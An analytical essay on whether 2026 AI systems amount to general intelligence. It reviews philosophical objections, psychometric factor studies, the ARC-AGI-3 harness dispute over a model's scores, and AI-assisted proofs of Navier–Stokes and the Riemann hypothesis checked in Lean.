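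*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply of 6 February, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Most adults have general intelligence in the everyday sense, but few would meet Google DeepMind's standard for Competent AGI, which uses skilled workers as the benchmark. If the five steps work, they show that a model has the kind of ability an ordinary person has. A company that claims AGI under a stricter definition still has to show that its model meets that definition.

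### Whether behaviour is enough

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, criticized the fourth step on Daily Nous. He imagined a giant look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It could pass any written test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who compiled it. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks the example still shows that intelligence is not just a matter of output. He adds that when we judge a stranger to be intelligent, we also know that the stranger has a human brain. In his comparison, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making imitation fruit.

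Maudlin is right that the same answer can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. A student who passes a law exam can nearly always do related legal work, but a developer may have tuned a model to that exam, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warned. This is a reason to demand better tests, but Maudlin goes further and says that no output could ever be enough evidence. The look-up table example does not support that claim for real models, which are far too small to store a reply to every conversation and so must work out answers to new questions in some other way.

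Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals, who cannot explain how they solved a task. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points to psychologists' methods as a guide for testing AI. One method is to change a detail that should not matter and check whether the subject still succeeds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 Oxford master's thesis by Kearns, cites several studies in which rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted models' scores. Those studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better, and the same method could be used to check.

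Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that language models process the form of language without understanding its meaning. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on strings of words cannot learn how words relate to the world. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk, but it cannot give useful help when one of the people asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender also criticized the 2023 essay in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), which describes the essay's claim as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

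Chen and colleagues answer the closely related objection that models have no inner representation of the world. They say having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a dropped cup would break if the floor were carpeted. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word.

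The octopus story makes a prediction and a claim about what should count as understanding. The prediction that a system trained on text would fail at unfamiliar practical questions has held up poorly, and many models now also learn from images and sound. The other claim is that correct answers don't amount to understanding unless they are connected to experience. That may be true, but an employer or a regulator has to deal with what the system does either way.

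### Bodies, goals and learning

Mitchell has also questioned whether anyone can separate cognitive skill from physical skill. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she called it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. People understand many abstract ideas through physical experience, as when they speak of a warm welcome. If she is right, there may be no clear list of purely cognitive tasks on which to test a machine.

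Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech with no loss of intelligence. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that this does not fit their own definition, since some of the cognitive tasks humans do involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet that definition. Hawking grew up able to move, so his case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a body.

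Another commenter, Will Conner, thought the real issue was feedback, because a body lets a creature act and learn from what happens. An AI agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages also gets feedback, though from a much narrower environment.

The comment concedes that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and he objects that the comment mostly just asserts that it doesn't. The ordinary use of the word "intelligence" doesn't settle the question, because people rarely meet anyone who can reason well about everything but has no goals of their own.

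The most damaging objection concerns learning. The comment considers the complaint that models need vastly more examples than children do, and replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays no worse than one who took a single year. That is a fair answer about how a model got its abilities, but Hassabis objects that a finished model stops updating what it knows. In-context learning helps only while the relevant material, or notes about it, remains in the model's context.

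David Duffy suggested a better defence in the same discussion. He compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs the ability to form new memories, and said that such a deficit does not mean a person lacks general intelligence. This supports the claim that models have general intelligence in the everyday sense. It is weaker support for the claim that they are AGI, because most people can learn a trade over several months, and a system that couldn't would be unable to do the many jobs that depend on this kind of learning.

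### Whether a mind can be modelled at all

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) reject the conclusion because they think AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour depends on a constantly changing context, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially, so even a very fast computer would have no adequate model to run.

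The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time for one individual equals the average over all possible cases. The argument's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with £100 has about 50p, while the average over all possible outcomes is more than £13,000.

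Machine learning works by reducing a model's average error on a set of training examples. A low average error predicts good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from a different distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee that a model will handle them well.

They consider two theoretical replies. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that the theorem does not show that training would find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing. The second is that the brain is a physical system, and a quantum computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that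 nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

These are good answers to anyone who thinks the theorems prove that AGI is achievable. But Chen and colleagues don't need a simulated brain, because on their account general intelligence doesn't have to work the way human intelligence does. Lacking a guarantee of success also doesn't prove that a system will fail. People have no guarantee that their experience will fit a new situation, yet Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately without preparation. Since they are strict materialists, they need to explain how the brain, a physical system, can do this if no computer can.

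They make a testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with constantly renewed tests whose material developers have kept out of training, though they admit that models continue to make modest progress on such tests. They also accept that flawed benchmarks don't show AGI to be impossible. If the machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis survives checking, it will be hard for them to explain, because no training set contained the answer.

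### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. He objects that AI researchers usually count abilities, while "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between them. A program with ten unrelated skills would have breadth but no general factor. Anyone using the term in Spearman's sense must show that AI models that are better at one thing also tend to be better at others.

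Models' scores on different benchmarks do tend to be correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Some of that arises because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% when he removed the trend over time. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66%.

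These figures are higher than the human one, but they don't mean that machines have more general intelligence than people. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large public collection of results seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Developers also train their models on overlapping text from the internet, which could make scores rise together. The study of 156 models acknowledges that the tests may also be too alike. Written tests alone cannot show whether skill at written problems goes with skill at learning a job.

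*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, by a narrow margin. But some correlations between questions remained that none of the six structures explained. Many of the models were also variants of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would.

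Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as laboratories specialise. It explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months, but each group had only seven models. He also reports that once he removed the factor, the remaining correlations between tests averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign that models trade one ability for another. That average is weak evidence, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of −0.25 whether or not the models make such trade-offs.

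Researchers also disagree about what the factor represents. *Defining Intelligence* treats AGI as the shared variance in AI systems' performance, but concludes that the evidence so far points more to "artificial achievement" than to intelligence. On that reading, a high score is like a person's good result in a subject they have studied, and may reveal little about how they would handle an unfamiliar problem.

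Another weakness of the psychometric objection is that a general factor describes differences within a population. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no variation to analyse and so no factor, but nobody would be less intelligent. A factor across 156 models therefore doesn't establish whether any one of them can do most human tasks, and neither would its absence.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the hidden trait and measuring generality directly. They define a model's generality as its expected score over *Q*, a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. They add that an average is not enough, because one system might fail only at the hardest tasks and another at trivial ones. This approach avoids the argument about *g*, but someone still has to choose *Q*. A model could do very well if *Q* consisted of office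 work and badly if it included nursing.

### General intelligence without transformation

Even if Chen and colleagues are right that today's systems have general intelligence, that does not automatically make the systems transformative. Billions of people already have general intelligence in the same sense, and people had it throughout the centuries before 1700, when the world economy barely grew. The effect of adding more depends on what it costs, how many copies of the systems can run, how reliable they are and what people allow them to do.

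According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues exclude speed, efficiency, profitability and autonomy from their definition of general intelligence and treat them as possible results of it. That is reasonable in an argument about minds, but speed and cost help determine whether a system like Cotra's virtual human would accelerate growth.

An oracle that only answers questions leaves people to ask them, check the answers and act on them. If a team spends a quarter of its time finding answers, an instant oracle still leaves three-quarters of the work, so the team can produce at most a third more. To double the team's output, the AI would have to take over half of the work, including tasks that nobody now gives it as questions.

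Transformation doesn't require general intelligence either, since narrow systems such as autonomous weapons could meet Karnofsky's longer definition. If someone could build a version of Maudlin's look-up table that answered every research question correctly, it would transform science without being intelligent.

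## Results on tests of general ability

We have to test a particular system, rather than rely on philosophical argument, to find out how well it copes with unfamiliar problems. But a test can make a system look more capable than it is. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. A test taker can also do badly just because the procedure is unfamiliar. Both problems affect the results for Astra, which scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same test, depending on the software around it.

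### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The test was ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. The foundation defines an AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they can, so its tests measure learning and avoid specialised knowledge. Its first two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) were puzzles in which the test taker had to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games.

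The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move at a time by pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine several mechanics. The designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide, and left out words, numbers and familiar symbols.

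The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished at first sight. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this standard and does not mean that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

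The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try moves at random until something works. Later levels count for more, and an AI cannot make up for an unfinished level by playing the others quickly. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first four limits the score to 10/15, or about 67%.

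At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, reached 7.8% by July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and context during a test or a job.

### Why Astra has two scores

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry written notes from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises older material. Sol's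 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize therefore ran Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results, using "Provider Adapter" to mean the harness that preserves reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
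| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did well at every setting. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than its best score on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. That setting should produce little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

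Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. TNW admitted making this mistake. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for a single generation of models.

### Judging the model or the whole system

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Engineers who have seen the games can build their own understanding of them into the software, and the score then partly measures the engineers. In an example from the technical report, a harness built by a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the standard harness.

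The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The human testers also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that evaluators should measure the whole system. It compares this to biology, where the same genes produce different bodies in different conditions and researchers plot the results as a curve. Evaluators could likewise plot what a model achieves alone, with memory, with search and with the ability to run code. That would be more useful than a single number to anyone asking about transformative AI, because firms and laboratories use whole systems.

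Judging systems also makes it easier to publish misleading comparisons. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. But *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents in unknown environments, explains that outside researchers can normally test systems only on the 25 public games. The official 30.16% comes from 55 harder games that the foundation keeps semi-private, so the two figures are probably not comparable. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

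### What ARC Prize concluded

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even on games it could solve. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's launch.

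However, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It warned when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove AGI, and repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games are small, have fixed rules and definite goals, and always respond to the same move in the same way. Much of life isn't like that; a manager, for example, may have to decide what the goal is and may not learn for a year whether the decision was right.

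This caution is more credible because the foundation gave it in advance. But its approach makes it hard for any single result to show that AGI has arrived. The foundation designs each benchmark to measure the remaining gap between people and machines, and looks for another gap when a model closes that one. The best evidence of AGI would then be that designers repeatedly failed to find new tasks that people can do and machines cannot.

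Astra's success at the games also does not show that it can keep what it learns. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that the learning "dies with the run". In another attempt to measure AGI, a system can lose a tenth of its marks just for failing to retain what it learns.

### A score based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, appeared in October 2025. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper compares AI with a well-educated adult, using a test based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory from a century of studies of how scores on different tests correlate. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrower ones.

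The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. In the adaptation task, the system has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards when it is told only whether each attempt was right.

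| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

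GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero only on storing new information from experience, such as the plot of a story it read yesterday or a user's instructions from last week. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which count towards the memory retrieval score.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against mistaking workarounds for abilities. They note that a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a lot of text into the model's context, but they consider this inefficient and expect it to fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman, by contrast, would accept written notes as a form of learning. A grader who agreed with him could give the same system up to ten more points.

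The total depends on other choices too. The test has no fixed set of questions, so graders must use judgement, and two graders could reach different totals for the same model. The equal weights are a convention. The test also excludes physical skills, and its examples are in English.

The project's website gives total scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both older than Astra, so these totals do not show how Astra would do. The ARC results alone would change the total very little, because Hendrycks and his co-authors count that kind of puzzle as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points. A full score in that category would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%. Astra may well be better than GPT-5 at other things, but those would have to be tested.

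### Combining uneven abilities

Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged". Progress can be uneven too. At Astra's launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as Sol, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times higher on the same harness. Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to Live Science. (Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks the following day.)

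Any overall verdict on a system with uneven abilities depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose the pass mark for AGI is 80%, and a system scores 100% on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and speed; 95% on reasoning and hearing; 90% on working memory and vision; 80% on memory retrieval; and 10% on memory storage.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% | AGI |
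| Geometric mean | 75% | Not AGI |
| Weakest ability | 10% | Not AGI |

The average counts a point on one ability the same as a point on any other, so excellent mathematics can make up for very poor memory. Judging by the weakest ability allows no such compensation. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows some, but it is zero if any score is zero. A system that scored 80% on every ability would have a lower average than this one but would pass by all three methods.

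*A Definition of AGI* simply adds up its ten scores, although it also compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Because a system with no memory storage could score 90% overall and still suffer from a kind of amnesia, the paper recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

The best method depends on what the system has to do. A translator can often work without remembering last month's documents, but someone running a year-long project can't. A system's weakest ability matters most when it has to replace a person completely. If people can fill the gaps, its strengths matter more, so a system that failed the AGI test for lack of memory could still transform a science.

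### Tests proposed since Turing

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with a much wider range of proposals and notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The oldest proposal in its table is the Turing test, which Alan Turing called the imitation game. The next is the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain. For both tests, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models but has no direct result for Astra. The Lovelace Test may also be too easy now, because nobody can trace in detail how a large neural network produces even an ordinary paragraph.

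Other proposed tests use real-world tasks. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the robot student test, a machine must earn a university degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A model that works only through a computer cannot pass the coffee test, however well it reasons. That failure matters to LeCun, who judges AI partly by driving and robotics, but not to anyone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks alone.

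The comparison also includes the ten tasks on which Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet at the end of 2024. They range from fairly ordinary tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases, to much harder ones, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-worthy discovery. In a post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. As a party to the bet, he has a stake in that assessment.

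Astra may be close on two of the tasks. One is to learn a new video game quickly and solve original puzzles in it. This resembles ARC-AGI-3, though commercial games are far larger and less tidy. The other is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI says it used Astra to do this for its proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but one success is not enough because the task covers arbitrary proofs.

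Forrester, a consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is reasonable for the tasks that call for prize-winning work, especially since Marcus also helped to write a definition that requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. But he and Brundage offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality, not as a minimum requirement for it, so a system could fail most of the tasks and still be AGI by a more modest definition.

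Forrester applies a much lower standard of its own. It says AGI has arrived because Astra meets its criteria for "competent" AGI, which works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. It is unclear why a system with those limits should count as general.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%. Its score was only a tenth of a point higher than Astra's, which is almost no evidence about whether the newer model learns better.

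Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training includes the test questions or very similar material, so that its score exaggerates how well it handles new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a likely case from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which represent each colour by a number. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not say which number stood for which colour or mention ARC. It had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

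Keeping the questions secret only partly solves this. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times covers most kinds of puzzle the secret test could contain. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the public ones, with different mechanics. Astra's score is therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained it on similar games.

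*A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones to see whether the score holds up. Such checks matter more when companies publish their own results. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing its launch post. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

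Astra's six scores with the adapter differ by only about three points, so choosing the best run explains little of that result. On the standard harness, its scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a company that reported only the best setting would give customers a poor idea of how the other settings perform.

### Why scores cannot measure impact

Even a perfect, uncontaminated test would measure only capability. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. In a contrast drawn by 虎嗅网, a weaker model that banks and hospitals can no longer work without would affect society far more than a laboratory model that passes every AGI test but that no real organisation uses.

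Cost is one reason that capability and impact can differ. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished. At those prices, a firm with this kind of work would still hire people, although the price of AI could fall quickly.

Impact also depends on trust, regulation and how people organise their work, but these do not affect a benchmark score. Astra would have scored 99.9% however many firms were using it.

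## The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that, unlike benchmark questions, had no known answers, so nobody could have trained the systems on the answers. As late as June, the best AI system had solved only six of the ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that it fell short of top mathematicians.

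### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (The institute's official statement of the problem accepts a breakdown under such a force as a solution.)

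Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem for a year and posted their own papers on the same day. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI had started only on 1 September, after rumours that Anthropic was close to a solution. OpenAI used a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing on several problems. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

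Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI wrote out its whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This took 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours. Cook multiplied the paper's 166 pages by 40 hours, a rule of thumb for a page of an undergraduate textbook, and then by 20 because research papers are denser. The factor of 20 is a guess, and he compared human labour with elapsed time on an unknown number of machines, so his conclusion that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude is too confident. But even if his estimate is 100 times too high, the job would have taken people over 1,300 hours.

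On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says each solves a well-known and important open problem, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. OpenAI said that results it had not written in Lean could contain errors. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, though he did not understand any of them. This check does not show that each file proves what its manuscript claims. Human experts have worked through at least one of the proofs, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This sets it apart from other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

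### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … He extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of these have a real part of exactly 1/2.

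If so, the primes stay close to their expected number. The standard estimate gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π, which is about 550 when *x* is a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's October release covered, is the weaker claim that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1, so it gives a looser limit on the error. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on Riemann's line, but such checks could not rule out an exception further along.

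### How independent groups checked the proof

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody has read it all, but nobody needs to in order to know that it is valid, because a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, illustrates this with the claim that 3 is odd. To prove it, someone has to supply a number *k* such that 3 = 2*k* + 1. If they supply 2, the kernel rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The check is the same whoever or whatever suggested the number, so Lean can check the work of a language model that often makes mistakes.

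Lean confirms only that a file proves the theorem written in it, which might not be the Riemann hypothesis. The code could define the zeta function wrongly or assume the hypothesis. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked that the code stated the problem correctly, that it compiled, that it proved the intended theorem and that the proof was valid. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for the library more than a year earlier, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording.

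The kernel could also contain a bug, so the reviewers ran other checkers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Five files hit a third checker's limit on computing steps but passed once Sutherland raised it.

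On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. The result could still be wrong if all the checkers had bugs that let the same error through, but this is very unlikely.

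Four days later Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow and one of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. On 26 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the shorter one and his software had found no errors, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Both versions also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that this does not cover conjectures about many broader families.

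### A proof that nobody yet understands

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett reports. Alpöge admitted on 23 November that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also conceded that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

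The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, appreciated the progress but said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, Alpöge has not yet produced one. But this is partly a dispute about the word "proof", because the checks are just as strong evidence that the hypothesis is true whichever definition is used.

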